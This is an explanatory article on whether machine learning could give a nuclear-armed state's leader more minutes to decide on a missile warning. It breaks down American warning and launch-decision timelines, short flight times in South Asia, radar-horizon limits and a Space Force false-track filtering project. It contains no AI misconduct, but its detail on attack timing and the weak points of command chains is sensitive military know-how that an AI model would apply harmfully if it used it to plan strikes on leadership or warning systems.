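# Artificial intelligence and the time taken by nuclear attack warnings

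## Missile warning and why minutes matter

Missile warning, or early warning, is the detection and reporting of missile launches by satellites, radars, computers and the crews who run them. It is the first part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems and procedures that carry warnings up to a country's leaders and orders down to its nuclear forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that American NC3 alone includes more than 200 separate ground, air and space systems.

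A nuclear-armed state that wants the option of firing before an attack lands has very little time to act. Its personnel must detect the launch, judge whether it is an attack, reach the leader, explain the choices, record the decision and get the order to the missiles, all while the attacking missiles are in the air. The time left for the leader to think is the deliberation time. For an American president, the Congressional Research Service (2024) reports less than ten minutes, and Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* estimates two or three at best.

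Some analysts expect machine learning (software that works out its rules from examples) to increase the minutes available for a decision. Others think the machines in the warning chain are already fast enough and that people take up the time.

The argument is mostly about the United States because more of its procedures are public. The National Security Archive (2019) says Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented, but it considers Vladimir Putin's remarks of October 2018 a strong sign that Russia also plans to strike back on warning.

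### The deadline that silos create

Since the 1960s the United States has kept some of its nuclear missiles in concrete silos. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* explains that a silo protects its missile against anything short of an almost direct hit. But a silo cannot move, and an adversary knows where it is. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress on where to put a new missile, started from the worry that Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. If warheads are that accurate, the United States can be sure of using a silo-based missile only by launching it before the warheads arrive.

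Other nuclear forces do not put the same time pressure on the leader. A submarine at sea is hard to find, so it can wait. Bombers have to take off in time, but their commanders can call them back, whereas the decision to launch a ballistic missile has to be final before lift-off. American officials saw the importance of this difference early. A National Security Council study from the "missile gap" years around 1960, published by the National Security Archive, expressed doubt that American doctrine would ever permit the launch of missiles that nobody could recall on warning information alone.

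Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack is the official American name for the option to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and critic of the practice, thought that the air force's bomber and missile command used "launch under attack" more narrowly, to mean a launch that commanders held back until they had confirmation. According to War on the Rocks, "launch on warning" describes the American policy better. Under either name, the president would be acting largely on data from remote sensors.

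Launch on warning is an option that no president is obliged to use, as its defenders stress and the Council on Foreign Relations notes. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* adds that a president who doubts the data can wait for the explosions and still retaliate. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that having the option would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" for Moscow. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear planning similarly said that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure how it would respond.

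Some people in the government thought this was a bad trade-off. William Odom, then on the White House national security staff, wrote in 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the silos were under attack. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a president in a hurry might fail to respond to a real attack or might order a nuclear response to a false warning. A few extra minutes could reduce either danger. Some people have also proposed removing the time pressure by delaying the response.

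### How long missiles fly

A Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) needed about half an hour to travel from its silo to the American missile fields in the central United States, by the Office of Technology Assessment's reckoning. The launch order could reach those fields as late as a few minutes before the warheads did. Those last minutes cover the sending, decoding and authenticating of the order, the launch sequence, the interval between the first missile's take-off and the last one's, and the escape of that last missile from the explosions behind it. So, for missiles in silos:

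deliberation time = flight time − time to detect, assess and notify − time to send the order and launch

"Assess" here means attack assessment, a responsible commander's judgement of whether a reported event is a real attack and how large it is. Machines can affect the two subtracted terms, but the attacker determines the flight time.

Submarines can make the warning time much shorter. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a missile launched from a submarine near the American coast would take 8 to 15 minutes to reach the central United States, and only 5 to 10 minutes to reach coastal targets such as Washington. It assumed that the Soviet submarine missiles of the day were too few and too inaccurate to be the main threat to silos. Their likely targets were command bunkers, communications links and the capital, which were less protected than the silos. The silos therefore have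 about half an hour before they are hit, while the people and equipment needed to order a launch may have less than ten minutes. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) considers an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

In theory, a submarine could cut the flight time further, to about the time an ICBM needs to launch, by firing its missile on a flattened path called a depressed trajectory. *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) calculated that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could hit bomber bases this way from up to about 2,000 kilometres. Hitting hardened targets would require a manoeuvring warhead. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) had already called this an unlikely role for Soviet submarine missiles, so the shortest figures are best treated as a physical limit.

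Better sensors have lengthened the warning of a nuclear attack before. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of radars that the United States deployed in the early 1960s, gave about fifteen minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, assured a senator in 1961 that this was long enough to assess the warning, convene the president's conference, send the order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Satellites that detect the heat of the rocket motor followed in the early 1970s and moved the start of the warning from the middle of the flight almost to its beginning. That very large gain is hard to repeat because the satellite already registers the launch after about one minute, according to the timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019).

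### The posts in the American chain

Blair's timeline and a 2011 Strategic Command instruction give the order in which a warning travels. Hayes (2026) examined the instruction in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Some of the procedures may have changed since 2011, but Hayes thinks the basic design has not.

1. Satellite crews at Buckley in Colorado, and radar crews at sites that include Alaska, Greenland and England, watch for launches and send out reports.
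2. The Missile Warning Center takes in the crews' reports, by voice if the data lines fail, and helps to establish what kind of event they describe.
3. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command, makes the attack assessment for North America through its commander.
4. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon alerts the president and brings the advisers together in an emergency conference.
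5. Strategic Command, or STRATCOM, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, assesses the warning as well, and its commander briefs the president on the possible responses.
6. The president decides, and has sole authority to do so, as the Congressional Research Service notes.
7. Launch crews on land, in submarines and in bombers authenticate the order and carry it out.

The chain is less orderly than a numbered list makes it look. The satellites send their data to NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon at the same time, so several posts work in parallel, and the Pentagon centre acts again later to turn the president's decision into a coded order. Still, nearly every post is a human level, meaning that a person there must pass on, check or approve something before it goes further.

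Part of the checking depends on having two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of the missile's motor, and radars later detect the missile itself. Confirming a warning with instruments that work on different physical principles is called dual phenomenology, and it guards against a fault or unusual natural event that might cause a false reading in one of them. Even so, according to the instruction that Hayes analysed, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

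### Old automation and machine learning

Computers became part of nuclear attack warning before the ICBM did. In the 1950s the United States began building SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, to defend North America against Soviet bombers. IBM, which made the hardware, describes it as the largest computer project in the world at the time, and Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, puts its cost at roughly three times that of the Manhattan Project. Computers at more than twenty sites sorted radar reports as they arrived and helped to direct fighters and missiles towards the bombers. The aim was to supplement "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man", in a phrase Sankaran quotes. People still worked at the consoles, using light guns to assign identification numbers to the aircraft on the screen.

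According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles by the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963. The air force concluded that ICBMs could destroy the SAGE centres long before the first bomber arrived. SAGE greatly sped up the processing of radar data, but American leaders still had less time than before because the other side had switched to faster weapons.

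SAGE followed rules written by people, and *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that today's missile warning still relies on such software to identify a launch and its trajectory. A simple rule might raise an alert whenever a heat source passes a certain brightness and moves along a ballistic path. An engineer can read the rule, and the same data will always produce the same answer. With machine learning, the engineer supplies many recordings of launches and other hot objects, and a training procedure adjusts the software until it tells them apart. The trained software may catch patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it is harder to explain. It also depends on its training examples, and almost none are available from nuclear war.

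The difference matters because "AI" in this debate can mean either kind. According to Saltini and colleagues, software in the American system already combines sensor data and characterises threats, tracks the readiness of the forces, shows leaders their options and the consequences, and composes the launch message once a person has decided. Software that shows leaders their options is an example of decision support, which selects, interprets or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. Any time saved by machine learning should be measured against this existing software rather than against manual work.

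### Would machine learning give leaders more time?

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, thinks that using AI in early warning might give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate, because a model recognises patterns faster than a person and can analyse more of the data. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, similarly argues that decision-makers would have more of the missile's flight time to decide if they received the relevant information sooner and in better order. Software could plausibly save time at more than one stage, for example by combining sensor data better to confirm a threat earlier, or by presenting the options more clearly to shorten the briefing. Both writers also warn that a false report of an attack could be disastrous, and neither estimates how many minutes AI would save.

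The opposing claim is that people cause most of the delay, so faster machines would add little. Sankaran comes close to this view. He writes that satellites detect a launch within seconds and that NORAD's computers already sort and compress the information before it goes up the chain, so AI might bring only "incremental improvements" in speed and quality. He does not explicitly say that people cause the remaining delay, but a timeline such as Blair's supports that conclusion. In it, the satellite data travel instantly, and the following minutes go to crews who must state their confidence, commanders who need a briefing and advisers who have to join the call. In 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment similarly judged that a connection between the command posts and the leaders who could order a launch would be the hardest thing to provide in practice.

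The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because people tend to merge three questions: whether a step gets faster, whether the leader gets more time, and whether the decision gets better.

Suppose new software processes a radar track in one second instead of twenty. This saves nineteen seconds if the NORAD commander is waiting for that track, but does not help if the commander already has it and is waiting for someone to answer a telephone. Engineers call the sequence of steps that determines the total time the critical path, and shortening a step outside it saves no time.

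Even if AI does save time in the warning process, the leader may not get longer to decide. Higgins worries that states may automate in order to respond more quickly, which would shorten the time for decision. In its 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, STRATCOM promises AI that will "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Speeding up a decision is a different aim from giving someone more time to make it, and nearly the opposite.

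More time does not guarantee a better choice either. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran cites, complained that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors", and a president in that position might do little with two more minutes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, could lead the president not to use the extra time at all. Sankaran proposes an algorithm that would generate arguments that the attack is not happening, to counter the fear of the moment. This might improve the decision even if it saved no time.

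## How the minutes are divided between machines and people

Whether faster machines give a leader more time depends on how long each step takes and which steps have to wait for others. The best-known public estimate is Lewis's timeline, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. It covers the half-hour between a Russian missile launch and the first explosions in the United States. The president has only two or three of those minutes, and the other steps take the remaining 27 or 28. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2016) credits the timeline to Lewis and his colleague Dave Schmerler at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It is an outside estimate, and according to a notice on the 2016 edition, NTI has not independently verified it.

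### A budget for thirty minutes

Blair's timeline gives a time for every step. He knew some of the procedures firsthand as a former launch officer for the Minuteman, the American silo-based missile, but his figures are estimates rather than an official schedule.

Other accounts of the first few minutes give times close to Blair's. For the Cold War systems, Himal Magazine allows about one and a half minutes for the sensor data to arrive and two and a half to interpret them. The total of about four minutes matches Blair's first two steps. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) imagine a sergeant at the Buckley satellite station in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate a warning and report it. The scene is based on open sources but is fictional, so its two-minute figure is only an illustration.

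| Step | Minutes after launch | Length | What takes the time | Source and kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 0–1 | 1 | Machine | Blair, estimate; Himal Magazine has 1.5 |
| Crews judge the signal and report their confidence | 1–4 | 3 | People | Blair, estimate; Himal Magazine has 2.5; Falcone and colleagues have under 2, illustrative |
| Staff notify the president and call the advisers | 4–9 | 5 | People | Blair, estimate |
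| STRATCOM's commander briefs the president | 9–10 | 1 | People | Blair, estimate |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | 7 | The president | Blair, estimate; Lewis has 2–3 in all |
| President states the choice and proves his or her identity | 17–18 | 1 | People | Blair, estimate |
| Pentagon centre writes and sends the order | 18–20 | 2 | People, with machines | Blair, estimate |
| Launch crews authenticate the order, set targets and unlock the missiles | 20–22 | 2 | People | Blair, estimate |
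| Missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 5 | Machine, on a preset schedule | Blair, estimate; Falcone and colleagues also have 5 for the launch sequence |

Excluding the president's seven minutes, these steps take twenty minutes, fourteen for people and six for machines. The split is rough because the warning crews read computer displays and the Pentagon staff use software to write the order. A step counts as a person's here if it ends when a person finishes.

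A faster computer could save little time even in the six machine minutes. Five of them go to a launch sequence whose timing planners fixed in advance, so only the one minute of detection could be shortened.

Older documents from the National Security Archive illustrate how a rule can take more time than a machine. In 1962 the secretary of the air force told President Kennedy that crews would be able to launch all twenty missiles of the first Minuteman complex in thirty seconds, once the complex was on normal alert. A later analysis by McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft and missile manufacturer, found that crews needed eleven minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out a launch command, plus four more to decode messages and transmit the command. The eleven minutes had once been six, but air force doctrine had lengthened the interval so that no crew would launch before all the others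 were ready.

Blair thought the McDonnell Douglas figure was out of date and that launching took three minutes at most. A 1975 study by RAND, a research organisation that worked for the air force, gave about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles were at high altitude. If these studies are reliable, the air force gained more time at this stage by changing its procedures than it could have gained from quicker electronics.

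These figures can now go into the formula for deliberation time. In Blair's timeline the first warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. With the earliest arrival, and with the briefing counted as part of notification, the sum is:

27 − (1 to detect + 3 to assess + 6 to notify) − (3 to send the order + 2 to prepare the launch + 5 for the missiles to leave) = 7 minutes

With an arrival at minute 30, the same steps leave ten minutes.

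### Why some accounts give the president six minutes or more

Ten minutes is also the upper limit Blair gave The Japan Times (2017), and it is close to the Congressional Research Service's "less than ten". So a good part of the disagreement could come from just a three-minute difference in when the warheads are expected to arrive.

Lewis's figure is much lower, probably because he doesn't count the time spent checking for a false alarm as time the president has to decide. In Blair's timeline, the president begins to deliberate at minute 10 with only the satellite warning, and the radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. A president who refuses to weigh the options until the radars confirm the attack may have only two minutes left, from minute 15 to minute 17, which is almost exactly what Lewis allows. Lewis may have reached his number another way, but the two timelines can describe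 nearly the same sequence of events.

The Office of Technology Assessment made the same distinction in 1981. It estimated that leaders would have less than fifteen minutes to decide, and that only five to ten would remain by the time sensors could predict where the warheads would land. Depending on the attack, the time available ranged from twenty minutes to none. These figures are official, but they describe a system the United States might have built rather than the one it had.

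The highest estimates leave out some of the steps. In *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, Brown and Lewis start from a flight of thirty minutes and subtract only the launch process, which takes two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarine missiles. The remaining 28 or 18 minutes still have to cover detection, assessment and briefing. For the decision itself, they quote a maximum of twelve minutes from a 2012 report by a commission of Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Lewis also produced the timeline that allows two to three minutes. The two figures are compatible because twelve is a maximum, but a reader who saw only one would form a very different idea of the president's position.

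The journalist Annie Jacobsen popularized the figure of six minutes, which also appears in the title of New Politics' *President Has Six Minutes to Decide on Nuclear War Launch*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she traced it to the memoirs of Ronald Reagan, who thought it irrational to decide on nuclear war because of a blip on a radar scope. Six minutes is in the range left for a decision in an ICBM timeline like Blair's. But a submarine missile would take five to ten minutes to reach Washington, so the figure may have started as a flight time rather than the remainder of a half-hour warning.

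### What a saved minute is worth

If software halved the two-minute assessment in Falcone and colleagues' scenario, it would save one minute, or about three per cent of a thirty-minute missile flight. But giving that minute to the president would increase the time to think by half if the president had two minutes, by a third if the president had three, and by a seventh if the president had seven.

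People can agree that machine learning would save one minute of a 30-minute warning and still disagree about how much that matters. Those who think it will make little difference can point out that the other 29 minutes are unchanged. Those who expect it to help can reply that the president has only the few minutes left over from the other steps, so one more is a lot. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) similarly argues that identifying a threat earlier leaves more time to consult advisers and weigh options.

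The percentage gain looks impressive partly because deliberation time is what remains after subtracting nearly everything else. The percentage is also very sensitive to error for the same reason. Lewis's and Blair's figures differ by four or five minutes, far more than the one minute saved in the example. Knowing that software would give the president a third more time requires knowing how much time the president has now to within about a minute, and the public estimates are much less precise than that. The actual time probably also varies from night to night, depending on how quickly people answer their phones.

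The saving might also be less than a full minute. Falcone and colleagues expect machine learning to relieve some of the pressure from growing volumes of radar and intelligence data. But in the scene they describe, the tools hide the raw data that the sergeant used to check warnings against. He can report faster if he trusts the software, but if he doubts it, he no longer has his quickest way to check the warning.

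Engineers have a general rule for this kind of problem. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share, so the rest of the job limits the total gain. Amdahl's law, in its usual form, is:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In Blair's timeline, assessment takes three of the twenty minutes not spent on deliberation, so p is 0.15. If the crews work twice as fast, s is 2 and the overall speed-up is about 1.08, which shortens the twenty minutes to eighteen and a half. Even if assessment took no time at all, seventeen minutes would remain, so better assessment software can save at most three minutes.

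Three minutes would still be a large gain for the president, who would have ten minutes instead of seven. And the law limits only the step that the software speeds up. People need nine minutes between the satellite's detection and the end of the briefing. Software that halved all nine would give the president eleven and a half minutes, more than any improvement to the satellites or the computers could.

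People take up most of the time, which is a strong argument against spending money on quicker sensors to save time, but a much weaker one against using machine learning to do some of the people's work, such as sorting the evidence or preparing the briefing. No software could eliminate all of the nine minutes, however, because someone still has to wake the president and get the advisers on the line.

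### Steps that run at the same time

The calculations so far assume that each step before the president's decision starts when the previous one ends, so every minute saved on a step gives the president another minute to decide. If some steps run at the same time, the president gains time only if the slowest of them gets shorter.

Blair allows three minutes for assessment and five for notifying the president and calling the advisers. These steps end at minute 9 if they run in sequence after one minute of detection. If the staff start calling as soon as the satellite data arrive, while the crews are still judging the signal, the assessment ends at minute 4 and the calls end at minute 6, so the briefing can start then instead of at minute 9.

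| Arrangement (illustrative) | Briefing can start, with a 3-minute assessment | Briefing can start, with a 1.5-minute assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Calls begin after the assessment | Minute 9 | Minute 7.5 |
| Calls begin during the assessment | Minute 6 | Minute 6 |

When the calls start early, halving the assessment time saves nothing, because the calls now determine how long the process takes. Starting the calls early saves three minutes on its own, twice as much as the faster assessment did, and needs no new software. The drawback is that staff would wake the president for signals that the crews might dismiss two minutes later.

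The real chain probably falls between the two arrangements. In Blair's account, the Pentagon centre may first ask the secretary of defense to approve notifying the president, and it may go straight to the president if the secretary is unavailable. But STRATCOM may start the conference before the Pentagon does, or its commander may ring the president's mobile phone. Senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events, and in Blair's account the conference includes whoever can be reached. Calling them therefore delays the process only for as long as the president is willing to wait.

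Radar confirmation also overlaps with another step, since it comes between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. Faster radar processing would therefore not add to the seven minutes for deliberation, but it could change what the president knows during them. If confirmation came at minute 12 instead of minute 15, the president would have both kinds of evidence for five minutes instead of two. The radars cannot confirm an attack until the missiles come within their view.

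A quicker launch procedure on board submarines would give the president no extra time, because a submarine at sea can wait to launch. According to Blair's interview in BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017), missiles start to leave the silos a minute or two after the order goes out, and submarines launch about fifteen minutes after it. In Blair's timeline, the first American submarine launches come at minutes 35 to 40, when Russian warheads have already exploded.

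### When the flight is shorter

Nearly all the steps before the decision take as long for a ten-minute missile flight as for a thirty-minute one, unless people hurry or skip some of them. The steps can therefore take longer than a short flight lasts, leaving no time for the decision.

| Attack | Flight time | Detection to end of briefing | After the decision | Left to deliberate | Left if assessment took no time |
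|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian ICBMs on American silos | 27 (estimate) | 10 (estimate) | 10 (estimate) | 7 | 10 |
| Submarine missile on Washington | 10 (top of an official range) | 10 (estimate) | 0.5 (estimate) | None | 2.5 |
| Pakistani missile on New Delhi | 7 (estimate) | 10.8 (illustrative) | 0.5 (illustrative) | None | None |

Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the American protocol dates from the early 1960s, when officials realised that missiles launched from land could arrive in thirty minutes and those from submarines in fifteen. The Office of Technology Assessment gives five to ten minutes for a submarine missile fired at Washington, and NTI gives about ten for one on a depressed trajectory.

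The deadline also changes. The president has to give the order before the capital is hit, but the silo missiles, if they are not under attack from the same submarines, can leave later. The Pentagon centre might not survive to send the order, in which case Blair expects STRATCOM's headquarters near Omaha to take over. So the only step to subtract after the decision is the half minute in which the president states the choice and proves his or her identity:

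10 − (1 + 3 + 6) − 0.5 = −0.5 minutes

In this case the president runs out of time thirty seconds before the briefing ends, so a faster assessment would matter a great deal. Halving the three-minute assessment would leave one minute for thought, and eliminating it would leave two and a half. With a five-minute flight, a faster assessment would make no difference, because the chain would still be two and a half minutes too slow even if the assessment were instant.

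A scenario by the Office of Technology Assessment gives two endings for an attack of this kind, depending on whether a full two-way link to the president is already open when the warheads land. In both, the command posts learn at minute 5 that missiles will hit Washington at minute 10, and they alert the president. Without the link, the airborne command post loses contact when the warheads land, nobody else can take over in time, and the silo missiles are never launched. With the link, the president authorises a launch on the condition that Washington is destroyed, chooses among the options and stays on the line. Detectors report the explosions in Washington at minute 12, and the command post's crew carries out the order at minute 15.

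The physicist Theodore Postol estimates that Russian leaders would have seven or eight minutes of radar warning of an American submarine attack, a quarter to a third of the warning time American leaders would have. He attributes the difference to weak satellite coverage (Postol 2022).

If the Russian chain is as slow as the American one in Blair's timeline, Russia's leaders would have no time to deliberate. Better sensors could still gain them a good deal of time, because Russia now detects an attack so late.

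**India and Pakistan.** Estimates of the flight time here vary, but all of them are short:

- Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated flights from expected launch sites to targets and found that they could take as little as 300 seconds.
- NTI gives about seven minutes from Pakistan to New Delhi and under six from India to Islamabad.
- *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* has five to ten minutes.
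- CISS, a Pakistani institute, puts it below three minutes, well under the minimum that Mian and colleagues calculated.

According to Scientific American, an early-warning radar such as the one India imported from Israel could detect a missile and determine its course within 110 seconds of launch. If the missile's flight lasts seven minutes, that leaves five minutes and ten seconds for everything else. Notifying and briefing the leader takes six minutes in Blair's American timeline. At that pace, India would run out of time even if a computer assessed the warning instantly.

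To give the Indian prime minister three minutes to think and half a minute to issue an order, the staff would have to assess the warning, reach the prime minister and finish the briefing in 100 seconds. Blair estimated that Americans need nine minutes for the same work. India's arrangements may well be quicker, since Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly that its prime minister has a nuclear "suitcase" with its own satellite channels. But they would have to be more than five times as quick, and even that would be too slow for a five-minute flight.

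Checking a doubtful warning would be harder still. Scientific American reports that American experts once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. A missile would reach New Delhi in less time than that. NTI considers it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either country's prime minister before the missile arrived. According to ThePrint, however, such short times are not unique to South Asia, because Europe lived with nuclear missiles nearby during the Cold War.

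Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2004), in *When early warning is no warning*, concluded that early warning systems have no significant use in South Asia and make an accidental nuclear war more likely. They proposed that India and Pakistan agree not to install them.

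## Detecting and identifying a launch

In Blair's timeline a satellite takes one minute to detect a launch, and crews take another three to judge the signal and report how confident they are. The machine-learning projects that the American military has announced for missile warning mainly concern these four minutes. People use more of that time than computers do, and the rest is spent waiting for the missile to do something that a sensor can register.

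### From a hot spot to a predicted target

A rocket motor leaves a plume of very hot gas, which an infrared sensor in orbit registers as a bright spot. Forest fires, gas flares and sunlight reflecting off high clouds can also make bright spots. Software on the ground therefore compares each image with the usual background, keeps whatever stands out and checks whether it moves as a rocket would. If it does, the software joins its successive positions into a track, the record of one moving object.

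The next step is to match the track to a type of missile. Missiles differ in how brightly and how long their motors burn, how quickly they accelerate and when they drop their stages, so the first few minutes of a track rule out many types. Knowing the type also helps to narrow down the target, because each type has a maximum range.

Predicting where the missile will land is simple once its motor has stopped. In Fox News' *New missile defense tech destroys incoming nukes faster*, a Pentagon official calls it "an easy mathematical formula". For a short-range missile, ignoring the air and the curvature of the Earth, the formula is:

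distance ≈ v² × sin(2θ) ÷ g

Here v is the missile's speed when the motor stops, θ is its angle of climb at that moment, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an intercontinental missile, the computer must also allow for a round, rotating Earth, but the calculation still takes far less than a second.

When the software raises an alert, people check it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes this process at Mission Delta 4, the Space Force unit that runs the American warning satellites and radars. A crew of about six hears three tones. The junior members call out what the data show, and a crew chief agrees aloud or objects. Two experienced operators must verify the missile's trajectory and profile before the crew notifies the Combined Space Operations Center in California, which works out who is in danger.

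Computers already do the detecting, the tracking and the first prediction. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls the present systems semi-automated because people still interpret the results. In April 2026 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said his forces could detect Iranian launches and pass the information on "in real time" (Combs, 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews share alerts within minutes, or even seconds. Neither account separates machine time from human time, so Blair's estimate of one minute plus three is still more useful.

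### What software can and cannot shorten

| Source of delay | What sets it | What better software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud over the launch site | The missile has to climb above it | Pick out a fainter signal through thin cloud, but not through thick cloud |
| Motor still burning | The final speed is open until the motor stops | Narrow the range of possible targets |
| Radar horizon | The Earth hides the missile from the radar | Nothing |
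| Filtering out the background | Computing, and crews dismissing false tracks | Shorten it |
| Joining tracks from several sensors | Data that arrive at different times and in different forms | Shorten it |
| Identifying the missile | Comparison with known types, and the crew's agreement | Shorten it, mainly by helping the crew |
| Predicting the impact point | The quality of the measurements | Combine measurements better; the calculation is already almost instant |

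Thick cloud would use up most of the minute Blair allows for detection. A missile that accelerates upwards at a steady 9.8 metres per second squared needs about 45 seconds to climb ten kilometres, roughly the top of a thick cloud layer. Under a clear sky the satellite could register the plume within seconds, as Sankaran says it does, so the two accounts need not conflict.

A missile's target cannot be predicted precisely until its motor stops, because the distance it flies depends on its speed at that moment. For a short-range missile, the distance varies with the square of that speed, so a missile whose motor stops at 90 per cent of the expected speed flies only about 81 per cent as far. While the motor burns, the track is compatible with a strip of possible targets. Software with a good library of missile types can narrow the strip, but it cannot establish when the motor will stop.

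After that the plume is gone, and radars have to pick up the missile. A radar beam travels in a nearly straight line while the Earth's surface curves away beneath it, which hides a distant missile until it has climbed high enough:

minimum height = R × (1 ÷ cos(d/R) − 1)

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and d is the distance along the ground from the radar to the point below the missile, with the angle d/R in radians. A missile 2,000 kilometres away must be about 330 kilometres up before the radar can detect it, and one 3,000 kilometres away must be about 780 kilometres up. A missile from deep inside Russia needs several minutes to get high enough and close enough for a radar in Greenland or Alaska to detect it, which fits Blair's estimate that the radars confirm an attack between minutes 10 and 15. A radar closer to the launch site, or a satellite able to follow the missile after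 its motor stops, could confirm the attack earlier, but faster processing could not.

Iran's attack on Israel in October 2024 is a smaller example of the same gap. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*, American sensors apparently picked up all 200 launches more or less at once, while Israel's radars could detect the missiles only later in their powered flight. Israel counted 180 missiles, which the article cites as a sign that Washington had not shared its detailed launch data. If so, Israel had to wait for the missiles to come within range of its radars because of a decision not to share that data, and better software would not have helped.

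Radars are also easier to attack than satellites. Whiting has said that attacks hit key radars during the 2026 war with Iran (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*). Software might get more out of the surviving sensors, but it cannot supply the measurements a destroyed radar would have made.

Software could bring detection itself forward by filtering out false alarms. Engineers choose how strong a signal must be before the system raises an alert. Lowering that threshold lets the system respond to a fainter, and so perhaps earlier, plume, but also makes it respond to more fires and reflections. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. A program that reliably removed false tracks would let the Space Force accept a lower threshold without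 overwhelming its crews. Every later step could then start sooner, though nobody has published an estimate of how many seconds this would save.

### The false-track project

The best-documented attempt at such a program began with a staff competition at Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its equipment. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that a team led by Anita McCorvey won three million dollars towards a project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. The software examines dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and sorts real events from false ones as the data come in.

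McCorvey's team said Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, or about one every seven minutes. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real events. If nearly all the potential events are false and the method performs as well in service, crews would have one to track about every half-hour.

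This measured gain is in workload rather than time. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives no figure for how much sooner a crew would report a real launch.

The claim that the program missed no real events is also hard to judge without knowing how many the study contained. McCorvey's team put the usual ratio at about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If the 100,000 tracks had that mix, only about 83 were real. A program that found all 83 could still miss up to 3.5 per cent of real launches in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. If it found all of 10,000 real tracks, that limit would fall to 0.03 per cent.

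Northrop Grumman was refining the software in January 2024, when C4ISRNET reported that the company planned to deliver it in early 2025. It was meant for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American constellation of warning satellites. Stengel wanted to reduce the number of false events that operators have to look at, whereas McCorvey said that the system would mark a track as unlikely to be a missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Hiding a track would save the crew more time than labelling it, since nobody would have to look at it, but could hide a real missile.

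Space Systems Command expected to accept the software for operations in the first three months of 2025. As far as the public record shows, neither the Space Force nor Northrop has announced its acceptance, and Agahi, writing in 2026, still says the benefits depend on the software succeeding.

The Space Force has been replacing the ground system that processes the satellite data with one called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). The squadron at Buckley accepted FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025. SciTec, which wrote the software, claims that it has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and detects more and stealthier threats sooner, but gives no figures (SciTec 2025). The Space Force's claims are more modest. Space Operations Command, which runs the satellites, expects more accuracy "at a faster cadence", and Space Systems Command quotes a program manager on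 "faster threat detection". Neither command mentions AI in its announcement or gives the time saved in seconds.

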